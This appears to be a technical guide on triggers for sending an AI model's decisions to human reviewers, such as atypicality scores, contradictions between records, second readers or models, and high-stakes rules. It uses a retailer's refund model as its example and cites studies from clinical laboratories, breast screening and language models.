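The atypicality is a constant, about 2.5 here, plus half the squared distance to the nearer centre. About 37% of approvals are at least as far from their centre as request A, but only 0.7% are at least as far as request B. The model's confidence is the same for both requests because it depends only on how much closer a request is to one centre than to the other.

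Nearest-neighbour distance does not assume that each class forms a single Gaussian cloud. Yuksekgonul and colleagues averaged an input's distance to its five nearest training cases and saw the same broad patterns as with Gaussians. If request B's five nearest neighbours are at distances of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, its score is 3. This method suits a retailer whose approvals form separate clusters for clothing and electronics, because a single Gaussian would be centred between the clusters, where there may be no requests.

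For a language model, the study used the negative log-likelihood of the prompt. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the ones before it, and the score is the sum of the negative logs of these probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 score 0.69 + 2.30 + 3.91, or 6.9. Longer prompts score higher because they have more tokens, so an operator should divide the score by the number of tokens or compare prompts of similar length. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the total, so some of their atypical prompts may just have been long.

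### What atypicality adds to confidence

Atypicality and confidence give four combinations, which the 2023 study names as follows. The refund examples are invented.

| | Typical input | Atypical input |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Reliable: a shirt in the wrong size, returned within a week | Extrapolation: the first refurbished laptop |
| **Low confidence** | Ambiguous: a common complaint that fits either decision | Untrustworthy: a damaged antique with a half-translated message |

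A confidence trigger already escalates the cases in the bottom row. An atypicality trigger also escalates the extrapolation cases. It helps with the ambiguous cases too, because a reviewer who knows that a request is ordinary but unclear can immediately ask the customer to clarify it.

The extra trigger is worthwhile only if the model is wrong on atypical inputs more often than its confidence suggests. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that, among inputs in the same confidence range, models were less accurate and more overconfident on the more atypical ones. For the retailer, this could change decisions near the cost threshold. Suppose the model gives 200 requests a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 91% of them, just above the 0.90 threshold. If it is right on 97% of the typical half and 85% of the atypical half, automatically deciding an atypical request has an expected error cost of $6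 (15% of $40), so each of those 100 requests justifies a $4 review.

The size of the effect varied. One network that sorted small images into ten classes had a calibration error below 0.01 on each of the four more typical fifths of the images and 0.142 on the most atypical fifth. A trigger for that network could escalate only the most atypical fifth. For a larger network on the thousand-class ImageNet collection, the error rose gradually, from 0.029 on the most typical fifth to 0.084 on the most atypical.

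Yuksekgonul and colleagues also proved a related result for logistic regression, a standard method of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They assumed that:

- the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution;
- the labels really do follow a logistic model, with small coefficients;
- the sample is large, and the number of features is a small, fixed fraction of the number of training cases.

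Atypicality is then half the squared distance from the origin. If we divide the inputs into equal groups by atypicality, the theorem implies that average overconfidence increases from each group to the next. In the proof, overconfidence is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of training cases, so doubling the training data would halve it.

The theorem supports the trigger less than it seems to, because it doesn't compare typical and atypical inputs at equal confidence. It averages overconfidence across all inputs at each confidence level, and shows that atypical inputs tend to get more extreme scores, where the average overconfidence is worse. A retailer could correct this by recalibrating its confidence score, without measuring atypicality. Only the experiments support the claim that the model is more overconfident on atypical inputs than on typical ones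 with the same confidence score.

Atypicality can also improve the confidence score. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides a network's log-probabilities by a single number that an engineer fits on held-out cases. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that atypical inputs required a larger divisor than typical ones, so they let the correction vary with atypicality. In the most atypical fifth of the ten-class images, ordinary temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.073, and their version cut it to 0.041. On photographs of skin conditions, their method improved accuracy and calibration for every skin-tone group without using skin-tone labels. The retailer could correct its confidence scores the same way and keep one threshold on the corrected score.

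### Evidence from language models

The 2023 study tested one language model, Alpaca-7B, which is very small by current standards. Its accuracy fell between the most typical quarter of prompts and the most atypical, from 68% to 58% on news articles, from 89% to 76% on film reviews, and from 74% to 54% on sorting questions by the type of answer they need. Calibration error changed less steadily. On news articles, it was 0.180 in the most typical quarter, lower in the middle two, and 0.202 in the most atypical.

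Many vendors hide both the features and the prompt probabilities. In *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024) instead asked four commercial models to answer medical exam questions, state their confidence, and rate how typical each scenario was from 0 (highly atypical) to 1 (typical). The researchers then multiplied the confidence by e^(A − 1), where A is the typicality rating. For example, a confidence of 0.90 with a rating of 0.5 becomes 0.55.

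This greatly improved calibration. For GPT-3.5-turbo on US medical licensing questions, calibration error fell from 0.351 to 0.084. But the formula can only lower a confidence score, and these models were badly overconfident, so even random ratings would probably have helped. The ranking of answers mostly got worse, with AUROC falling in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. When the models rated each symptom separately, AUROC rose in 8 of the 12, but calibration improved less. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Qin and colleagues found no consistent relationship between rated typicality and accuracy. A retailer that asks its model "how unusual is this request?" should therefore test the answers as sceptically as it tests stated confidence.

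The closest evidence for newer models is about task difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Rare inputs are often hard, which would fit the 2023 pattern, but common inputs such as routine tax calculations can also be hard, and a request about an obscure product can be easy. The retailer therefore has to check on its own data whether the model makes more errors on unusual inputs than on typical ones when its confidence is the same.

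### Why a new input can look familiar

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue against using distances like these to detect new kinds of input in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A feature distance measures whether the network's representation of an input is unusual, but an entirely new input can still have an ordinary representation.

They trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not produced features that distinguish dogs from cats, because those features don't help tell cats from trucks, so the dogs ended up among the cats. The retailer's laptop request could end up among the shirts for the same reason.

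Tuning the distance can't fix this, because two inputs with the same features get the same score from any method that uses only those features. To estimate how much error this causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and new inputs, an advantage that a real detector doesn't have. Even with features from the largest image model they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on a difficult set of new ImageNet-like classes. They call this shortfall irreducible, but it is an estimate, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

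Useful features may also be present but obscured by irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average when they kept only the directions that best separated the new inputs from the old. But they needed examples of the new inputs to choose those directions, and the directions that worked best for one kind of novelty made detection of other kinds worse.

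A perfect model of the familiar data wouldn't solve the problem either. In an example from the paper, familiar inputs are numbers from a Gaussian centred on 0, new ones come from a Gaussian centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Flagging the numbers with the lowest density under the true familiar distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it flags −2 as readily as 2. Flagging the largest numbers gives 0.92, because it uses the direction of the change, which can't be learned from the familiar data alone.

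### Replies and partial remedies

The objection applies most directly to the claim that a score can tell new inputs from old ones. An escalation trigger is meant to find cases the model is likely to get wrong, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that they aren't trying to draw a line between "in" and "out". An atypicality score could miss many new inputs and still justify the reviews if the model gets enough of the flagged inputs wrong. (The section on comparing triggers covers benchmarks that score these detectors on classifier errors.) But this reply doesn't work for the dogs, because the model labels them all wrongly and their features look like those of cats, so the trigger misses errors as well as new inputs.

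The gap may also be small in practice. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) removed one type of document at a time from a classifier's training data and tested whether distance could identify it as new. Over four types, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.85 to 0.92. A classifier trained with labelled examples of the new type reached 0.96 to 0.99. In the hardest case, a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the classifier with labels reached 0.88 and the best detector without them only 0.60. The retailer can expect distance to work fairly well on some new product lines and hardly at all on others.

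Some apparent failures come from a faulty test. In one benchmark that Balachandran audited, the supposedly new class was office memos, but memos were in both the model's training data and the reference data that defined "familiar". Mahalanobis distance scored 0.555. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the model, it scored 0.937. A retailer that wants to test its trigger on "new" electronics requests must remove electronics from both sets of data. If it can't retrain the model, it can remove them from the reference data alone, which was enough to restore detection in Balachandran's tests on image classifiers. However, this doesn't show how a model that had never seen electronics would represent them.

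Li and colleagues examined the usual remedies and found limits to each:

- **Training on outliers.** An engineer can train the model to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar inputs. This improved detection on most of their benchmarks of new classes, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the model should simply have handled.
- **Adding an "other" class.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.
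- **Combining several models.** Disagreement among models reflects uncertainty about how to fit the familiar data. More training data reduces that uncertainty, though new kinds of input keep arriving.
- **Using a larger model.** Larger models learn more features that reveal novelty, but slowly.

An adjustment that takes less work is to shrink the covariance matrix by blending it with one that treats every direction alike. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so a feature that barely varied in the training data can dominate the score. If its standard deviation was 0.01, a change of 0.1 adds 100 to the squared distance, ten times request B's total. Li and colleagues found that detection improved steadily as they moved the matrix towards the uniform one. In Balachandran's tests, shrinkage raised AUROC in most settings, by up to 0.08, and lowered it slightly in a few. The retailer should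 try several amounts of shrinkage on held-out requests.

### Start with simple checks

A system can detect many unusual inputs without a learned score. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish inputs outside the domain a system was built for from gaps in its training data and gaps in what it learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, a rare European sign may be missing from its training data, and it may fail to recognise a third sign because of its training settings, even with adequate data. A written rule can catch inputs outside the domain if something such as the car's location reveals them. Detecting the rare sign requires an atypicality score, but that score may miss the third sign because it may look typical.

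Hodge and colleagues also list ordinary causes of unusual data, such as a blurred camera or one program sending Fahrenheit to another that expects Celsius. The retailer's equivalents are a price in yen that the system reads as dollars, a delivery date in the future, an empty courier field, or a product code that doesn't appear in the training data. A few lines of code can check for all of these. Reviewers can see from these checks what is wrong, whereas "atypicality 7.5" doesn't show them where to look. The checks also catch the laptop whose features resemble those of shirts, because its product code is new.

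Range checks miss unusual combinations. Refunds of $30 are normal, and so are refunds for sofas, but a $30 refund for a whole sofa is odd. A learned score can flag such combinations without anyone listing them in advance, provided its features include both the amount and the item. The retailer should start with the simple checks, then add a learned score if it catches errors they miss.

### When the training data is unknown

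A retailer that uses a vendor's language model can't compare new requests with the model's training data, but it can compare them with its own past requests. An embedding model turns each request into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The retailer can then score a new request by its average distance to the five nearest past requests. The score shows whether the retailer has any record of how the model performs on similar requests. That may be more useful than knowing what the model has seen in training, which the score doesn't reveal.

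For factual questions, public data can stand in for the training data. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) used the number of Wikipedia links a film or city has in different languages to estimate how familiar it would be to a model. For pairings, they used the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both items. They also had models estimate popularity themselves and found this a reasonable substitute.

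Whichever score it uses, the retailer should set the cutoff using past requests left out of the reference data. A request already in the reference data is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, so it looks more typical than a new one would. To reserve 40 of the 100 daily reviews for this trigger, the retailer sets the cutoff so that 4% of the held-out requests score above it.

### Unusual but easy, ordinary but wrong

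An atypicality trigger wastes reviews on inputs that are unusual but easy. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* (Lundström and Lindvall, 2022) describes the appeal of sending a person only the medical images that a model wasn't trained for, but notes that a shift in the inputs doesn't necessarily affect the model's analysis. Suppose the retailer launches gift cards, and requests about them make up 80 of the 100 most atypical requests one day. If the model gets 99% of them right, those 80 reviews would catch about one error, while 80 random reviews would catch four.

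The retailer can use the review results to correct this. If reviewers find no errors in 80 gift-card requests, the true error rate is very likely below 4%, well under the 10% at which a $4 review is worth its cost. The retailer can then add those requests to its reference data so that later ones no longer look atypical. It should still review a few at random in case the error rate changes.

Errors on ordinary-looking cases are harder to deal with because the trigger doesn't flag them. Ni and colleagues show how a language model can make such errors, using ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and questions about basketball players' birthplaces. Only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, because it kept naming the same cities. The median wrong city had 186 Wikipedia links, compared with 75 for the correct one. On questions about films and songs, models tended to be more confident in wrong answers that appeared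 more often alongside the subject of the question. This tendency was no weaker in a 32-billion-parameter model than in a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. A trigger that escalated only obscure answers would miss errors that name well-known cities.

A dishonest customer can deliberately get a low atypicality score by copying the wording and price range of common refund requests. The courier's record may contradict the customer's story, but an atypicality score isn't designed to compare the two.

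## Flag cases whose evidence conflicts

A customer writes that a parcel never arrived, but the courier's record shows a signature at the right address. Each document looks ordinary on its own, so the conflict appears only when someone compares them.

The evidence on a case can conflict in three ways: its records can contradict each other, two readers can reach different decisions, or a second model can assign a low probability to the first model's answer. Only the first is strictly a property of the input, and an operator can check for it before running any model. The other two require at least one decision on the case. None of the three relies on the model's confidence in its own answer, so they may catch errors that the model makes with high confidence.

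### Records that contradict each other

Clinical laboratories have the longest experience with this kind of trigger. Many use software that releases a test result automatically if it passes a list of rules and otherwise holds it for a specialist. One common rule, the delta check, holds a result that differs too much from the same patient's previous one. Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it in 1974 to find samples labelled with the wrong patient's name, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*.

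Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, published the full rules of a Turkish hospital laboratory that runs about 270,000 tests a month. For most tests, the software looks for a previous result from the past 90 days and holds the new one if the percentage change exceeds

limit = Z × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_W²).

CV_A is how much the analyser's readings vary, and CV_W is how much one person's level naturally varies, both as percentages. The formula includes √2 because the old and new results both vary. With Z set to 1.96, about 5% of repeat results from patients whose condition hasn't changed will exceed the limit by chance. If the analyser varies by 3% and the patient by 4%, the limit is 1.96 × √2 × √(3² + 4²), or about 13.9%.

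The laboratory's limit for the change between two potassium results is 14.4%. If a patient's potassium rises from 4.0 to 4.7 mmol/L, both results are normal, but the software holds the second because the change is 17.5%. The limit is 5% for sodium, which the body controls tightly, and 95.1% for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation that can rise quickly.

Other rules compare results from the same patient. Direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it can't be larger. Potassium above 7 mmol/L together with calcium below 8 mg/dL suggests that an additive from another tube has contaminated the sample. When a rule stops a result, the specialist also sees which rule stopped it.

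The retailer can write similar rules. A refund larger than the price paid is impossible, like the bilirubin result, while a returned laptop that weighs 200 grams is very suspicious but not impossible. A customer's jump from one returned item last year to six this week resembles a failed delta check and may have an innocent explanation.

### How to choose the comparison and its limit

An operator without a formula for natural variation can set limits from past cases. In *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021) used a year of results from a Barcelona hospital to calculate the change from each patient's previous result. They set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of these changes, which for potassium were a fall of 19% and a rise of 22%. These limits are wider than the Turkish ones because changes in hospital patients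 also reflect illness and treatment.

They then tried the limits on 43 reports that staff had identified as wrong. In 31, fluid from a drip had contaminated the sample, and the other 12 carried the wrong patient's name. The potassium limit alone flagged 64% of the errors in reports that included potassium. Using all the limits flagged every error, as did using only those for potassium, albumin, creatinine, glucose and haemoglobin.

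The evaluation included only errors that the laboratory's existing checks had already found, so that perfect score doesn't measure how well the limits catch errors those checks miss. The limits also flag 10% of ordinary results by design. If the five tests varied independently, at least one would exceed its limit in 41% of ordinary reports. Some of the tests vary together, which would lower that figure.

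The best test to compare depends on the error. Comparing creatinine exposed 10 of the 12 mislabelled samples and comparing potassium only 6, but potassium did better on contamination, exposing 21 of 30 samples against creatinine's 15 of 31. The Croatian guidelines *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) help explain the difference. They recommend delta checks for tests that vary much less within one person than between people. The ratio of within-person to between-person variation is 0.27 for creatinine and 0.74 for potassium, and the preferred ratio is below 0.6. By the same reasoning, a retailer looking for hijacked accounts should compare delivery addresses before order values, because addresses rarely change for one customer and differ between customers.

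Every such comparison needs an earlier record. Only 55% of the potassium results in Barcelona had a previous result, and first-time customers have no earlier record.

### What automatic release saves and what it misses

The Turkish rules released 71% of test results automatically, but only 21% of tubes had all their results released. One held result is enough to involve a specialist. If results passed independently, we would expect about 21% for tubes with four or five tests each. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports a smaller drop for four clotting tests. Each test passed more than 90% of the time, while 79% of the 83,699 samples passed all four.

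Other laboratories report similar rates for whole samples. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a system that released 75% of 57,488 specimens. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* covers a single diabetes test. About 80% of specimens passed, and the delta check held only about 1%.

The retailer should therefore count flagged requests as well as flagged fields. Ten independent checks that each flag 2% of requests will together flag about 18%, or 183 requests a day, but the retailer can review only 100.

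Most delta-check alerts reflect real changes in the patient. In *Delta check practices and outcomes*, Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017) followed 6,541 alerts from 4,505 testing episodes at 49 laboratories. Staff found a testing problem in 234 of the episodes, or about 5%, mostly interference, contamination or clotting. Illness, treatment and transfusions explained many of the other alerts.

Only 12 episodes, or 2.7 per 1,000, involved a mislabelled sample, the error Nosanchuk and Gottman designed the check to catch. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 4.3 mislabelled samples per 1,000 overall. On these figures, the alerts led staff to mislabelled samples no more often than random checks would have. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different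 hospitals and the laboratories probably missed some swaps. Ford (2015), reporting on the same 49 laboratories, gives one reason for missed swaps. Staff checked the current sample 36 times as often as the previous one, although 23.8% of the problems lay in the previous one. A conflict doesn't show which record is wrong, so a reviewer should get both and have time to question either.

A trigger that finds one error in 19 reviews can make sense for a laboratory, where an error could harm someone and a reviewer may only have to look up whether the patient had a transfusion. It would lose money for the retailer, because each review costs $4 and each error caught saves $40, so reviewers must catch at least one error in every ten reviews to break even.

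Finding out how many errors pass the rules is harder. During a trial of the thyroid system, two senior technologists rechecked 151 of the 4,540 released results and found no missed errors. That is reassuring, but a sample of this size does not rule out an error rate of up to about 2%.

*Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* (Maucione, McLamb and colleagues, 2026) found many more missed errors by using later evidence. When drip fluid dilutes a blood sample, all the counts fall together and then recover in the next sample. The researchers trained a model to recognise this pattern and applied it to a year of blood counts at two US institutions, limited to those with other counts within 48 hours before and after. The model flagged about 2% as contaminated, all of which the laboratories had reported without a comment. In tests against expert review, it found only 35%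 to 40% of contaminated samples, and about 81% of the samples it flagged were contaminated, so the true share was probably 4% or more. Of the red-cell transfusions that the researchers could match to such counts, 6% to 9% were potentially unnecessary.

This model can't work as a live trigger because it needs the next sample, but the retailer could easily use the same approach to find past errors. It could look for "lost" parcels that the courier later recorded as delivered, or "unopened" returns that the warehouse later found used, and count how many of those refunds its rules had let through.

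### Testing for contradictions in text

Laboratory results are numbers in fixed fields, while much of the retailer's evidence is in emails, photos and chat logs. The retailer could ask a language model whether the documents contradict each other, but it would have to measure how often the model detects a contradiction. It may be easier to have the model copy the item, price and dates from each document into a table, then compare them with ordinary code. A reviewer can then see which entries differ and check whether the model copied them correctly.

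Sürmeli and colleagues simulated sample swaps instead of waiting for real ones. They took pairs of consecutive blood counts from the same patients, swapped the second count between patients on the same ward on the same day, and trained a classifier to tell swapped pairs from genuine ones. The best single measurement, the average size of red blood cells, gave an AUROC of 0.89, and combining several measurements raised it to 0.98. However, the researchers caution that false alarms may be too common for routine use because real swaps are so rare.

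To test its system, the retailer can swap courier records between similar orders from the same day, mix the altered cases with untouched ones, and count the contradictions the system finds and its false alarms. Swapped records are probably easier to spot than a story that a customer has adjusted to match the tracking page.

### Two readers who disagree

A second reader can catch errors even when the records don't contradict each other, but this means reading every case twice. Breast screening has good data on this, because many European programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram. An AI system can add another reading cheaply, leaving people to examine only the disagreements.

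Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, studied such a system at four sites in Hungary. Two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. If they decided not to recall the woman for further tests but the AI flagged the images, another experienced radiologist reviewed them with the suspicious regions marked. Across the extended pilot and the first seven months of routine use, this extra review found 24 more cancers among about 25,000 women and led to 70 more recalls.

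In routine use on 15,953 mammograms, the AI flagged 1,186 that the radiologists had cleared, and the extra reviews found 11 cancers. Four other missed cancers were known at the time of the analysis, so the trigger caught 11 of the 15 known missed cancers, or 73%. Reviewing the same number of cleared mammograms at random would have caught about one. The 73% is probably too high, because a cancer that both the radiologists and the AI missed may not be diagnosed for years.

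A stricter threshold would have avoided most of the reviews. In a simulation, it flagged 457 mammograms in routine use, 729 fewer than the original threshold, and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers.

A German study by Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, also used AI alongside two radiologists. Adding the AI revealed 10 more cancers among 15,356 women and raised the number of cases sent to a consensus meeting from 1,403 to 2,264. Nine of the 10 cancers were invasive, all of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. The AI was therefore useful as an addition, but its agreement with a radiologist did not prove that a woman was healthy.

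In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a second reader has more to find. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system that sent a case to a breast specialist when the AI marked it as suspicious for cancer but the radiologist had not recalled the woman. If the specialist also found the case suspicious, the two doctors discussed it and the original radiologist made the final decision. Specialists reviewed 8% of the 208,891 examinations. After the system was introduced, radiologists found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, up from 4.6, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%.

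The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the specialist reviews, because the same AI also helped the radiologists with their first reading. The study compared two periods without randomising patients, and seven of its nine authors worked for the AI's maker or held shares in it.

| Study | Extra cases reviewed | Extra cancers | Reviews per extra cancer | Extra recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
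| Ng and colleagues, routine use | 1,186 | 11 | 108 | 48 |
| The same, with the stricter threshold (simulated) | 457 | 10 | 46 | 24 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 10 | 86 | 149 |
| Louis and colleagues | 16,763 | about 207 | at least 81 | about 1,250 |

The US figures for extra cancers and recalls are the differences between the actual totals and the totals expected at the earlier rates. The real number of reviews per cancer is probably higher than 81, because that figure is correct only if the specialist reviews found every extra cancer.

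About 100 reviews is a reasonable price for finding a cancer early. At $4 each, it would be a terrible price for stopping a $40 refund error. But missed cancers are much rarer than refund errors, so the retailer could expect a better return from a second reader of similar quality. (Screening programmes can also use AI to reduce the number of readings, and a model can learn to predict from an image whether doctors will disagree. Later sections cover both.)

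### A second model that finds the answer surprising

The retailer can also use a second language model to check the first. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give the second model, the verifier, both the question and the first model's answer. The verifier processes the text once, without writing anything, and the researchers read off the probability it gave to each token of the answer.

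Cross-model perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_v(token)),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_v is the verifier's probability for each token, given the text before it. If an answer has three tokens and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.1, and the perplexity is 10. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the verifier expected exactly this answer.

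Cross-model entropy instead measures the verifier's uncertainty about the token at each position, whatever the first model wrote there. Suppose the first model approves a refund. If the verifier gives "approve" a probability of 0.02 and "refuse" 0.98, the perplexity is 50, but the entropy is only 0.10 because nearly all the probability is on one answer. If it gives each 0.5, the perplexity drops to 2 and the entropy rises to 0.69. Perplexity is therefore suited to flagging cases where the verifier strongly favors a different answer, and entropy to flagging cases where the verifier is also uncertain.

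Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven open models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, cross-model perplexity identified wrong answers better than the first model's entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. Its average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for entropy. In one pair, entropy was at chance (0.50), while cross-model perplexity reached 0.90.

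The advantage was smaller on school mathematics (0.62 against 0.58). On trivia questions without a supporting text, the model's own entropy did slightly better (0.78 against 0.75). The worst case was Mistral-7B checked by Qwen-7B, which has nearly the same accuracy on trivia. Perplexity scored 0.42 for this pair, and Mistral-7B's own entropy scored 0.85.

In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked, and often much more accurate. If a verifier is far more accurate, the retailer should consider having it decide the refunds instead. Accuracy doesn't explain the whole result, though. On MMLU, a larger gap between the models didn't make the signal noticeably better, and some of the best pairs were models of similar size from different developers.

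The retailer may do better with the simpler method of having the second model answer the question independently and comparing the two answers. Among model pairs with a clear accuracy gap, this was about as good as perplexity on MMLU and much better on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.62. It takes more computing because the second model has to write an answer, but the extra cost is likely to be small beside a $4 review. It also works when a vendor hides the probabilities. Asking the second model directly whether the first answer was right did little better than chance on everything except mathematics, where its AUROC was 0.60.

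### Why a second opinion can add nothing

A second model helps only with errors it doesn't share. Suppose the retailer runs another model on its 1,000 requests and sends every disagreement to a reviewer. Each model must either approve or refuse, so when both are wrong about a request, they agree and the request doesn't reach the reviewer.

| Second model's errors | Errors that both models make | Requests in dispute | First model's errors caught (of 50) |
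|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 (about what chance would produce) | 94 | 47 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 |

When the two models are equally accurate, half of their disputes are errors by the first model, however many errors they share. A retailer that checks only the disputed cases would see reviewers overturn half of them and might conclude that the trigger works well, even if it catches only 10 of 50 errors.

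Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested two copies of the same model, which should share nearly all their errors. The copies differed in precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. Many people who run a small model on their own computer have copies at different precisions. Khan and T had an 8-bit copy answer 8,398 multiple-choice questions and measured how far a lower-precision copy disagreed with it.

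The disagreement added almost nothing to the 8-bit copy's own entropy, which doesn't require running a second copy. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, disagreement detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for entropy. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, disagreement scored 0.001 lower than entropy. Adding random noise to the smaller model's weights worked about as well as lowering the precision. Using a much cruder 3-bit copy was counterproductive. It answered almost at random, so it disagreed most with the 8-bit copy's confident answers, which were more often right.

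Shared errors are the most likely explanation for the gap between the two studies. If a model has learned something false, rounding its weights slightly won't correct it, and both copies will give the same wrong answer. Rounding mostly changes the answer when the top answers were nearly tied, and entropy already identifies those cases. A model from another developer was trained differently, so it is more likely to make different errors. Gorbett and Jana's results support this. For one pair of models on MMLU, perplexity was about nine times as high when only the first model was wrong as the average across all other cases, including those where both were wrong. But the two studies used different models and questions, so they don't isolate the effect of shared errors.

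Khan and T did get a useful signal from a single model by moving each answer option along by one place, asking the 8-bit copy again, and comparing its probabilities for the same options. This raised the AUROC to 0.732, which is 0.049 higher than entropy's. Perhaps some wrong answers depended on the order of the options, which rounding the weights doesn't change. The retailer could try swapping the order of the customer's message and the courier's record.

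Before paying for a second model, the retailer should test it on the 1,000 labelled requests already collected to test the confidence score, and count how many of the first model's 50 errors it repeats. The retailer should compare several candidates, because the most accurate one may share more errors with the first model than a slightly less accurate one from another developer. It should also read the shared errors. If both models approved a refund based on the same forged receipt, a third model that reads the receipt will probably approve the refund too. In that case, the retailer needs a record that the customer couldn't alter, such as the weight of the returned parcel.

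## Send high-stakes cases to a person by rule

The triggers in the last three sections are based on signs that the model is wrong. A large refund isn't such a sign, since a model may decide $4,000 requests as well as $40 ones, but a mistake on a large refund costs more. If the model has a 98% chance of being right, the expected cost of letting it act alone is $0.80 when an error would cost $40 and $80 when an error would cost $4,000. A $4 review is therefore worth its cost only in the second case.

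### Why a confidence threshold stops working

In principle, the threshold covers high-stakes cases, since it is higher when an error would be more serious. But it is hard to check that the model meets it.

| Cost of an error | Confidence needed to skip a $4 review | Error-free cases needed to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 90% | 29 |
| $400 | 99% | 299 |
| $4,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

The last column comes from a short calculation. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing n cases in a row without an error is (1 − e)^n. For an error rate of 0.1% and 3,000 cases, that chance is about 5%. A retailer that finds no errors in 3,000 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. (A handy shortcut is that the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.)

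A single error in the sample raises the number of cases needed to about 4,700. A good model can also easily fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half of what the threshold allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error.

The sample must also contain only expensive requests that the model scored at 99.9% or above, because its error rate on cheap ones may differ. If the retailer gets two $4,000 requests a day, collecting 3,000 of them will take more than four years, and the vendor will have replaced the model long before then. The test also requires people to check 3,000 expensive refunds, which they would do anyway under a rule that sends all such refunds to a person.

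The rule is cheap by comparison, at $8 a day for two reviews. If the model gets 5% of these requests wrong and the reviewers catch every error, the reviews save an average of $400 a day. If it gets only 0.05% wrong, they save an average of $4, and the retailer loses $4 a day on them. The retailer doesn't know which error rate is right, but it hardly needs to, because the reviews cost so little compared with what they might save.

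At $400 the case for a fixed rule is weaker, since a few hundred labelled cases can show whether the model is good enough. The retailer can set its cutoff by dividing the cost of a review by the lowest error rate it has verified. Suppose its labelled sample includes 600 requests with scores above 0.99, all decided correctly. The error rate is probably below 0.5%, so with reviews at $4 each, the cutoff is $4 / 0.005, or $800. Any request where an error could cost more than that goes to a person, whatever its score. This cutoff may be too high if most of the 600 requests were for cheap goods, because dishonest customers have more reason to target expensive ones.

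### How to grade the stakes

The stakes of an action aren't always financial, though money is the easiest stake to measure. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) covers an early agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. OpenAI graded the agent's tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. Without safeguards, the agent made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order, which is the only one of the five that a rule based on price might have flagged.

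Reversibility depends partly on whether the action reaches outside the system. The retailer can correct a draft email without anyone noticing, but it needs the recipient's cooperation to correct one it has sent. Reversibility also depends on whether anyone will report the error. A customer will probably complain about being wrongly refused a refund, but probably won't report being wrongly paid one.

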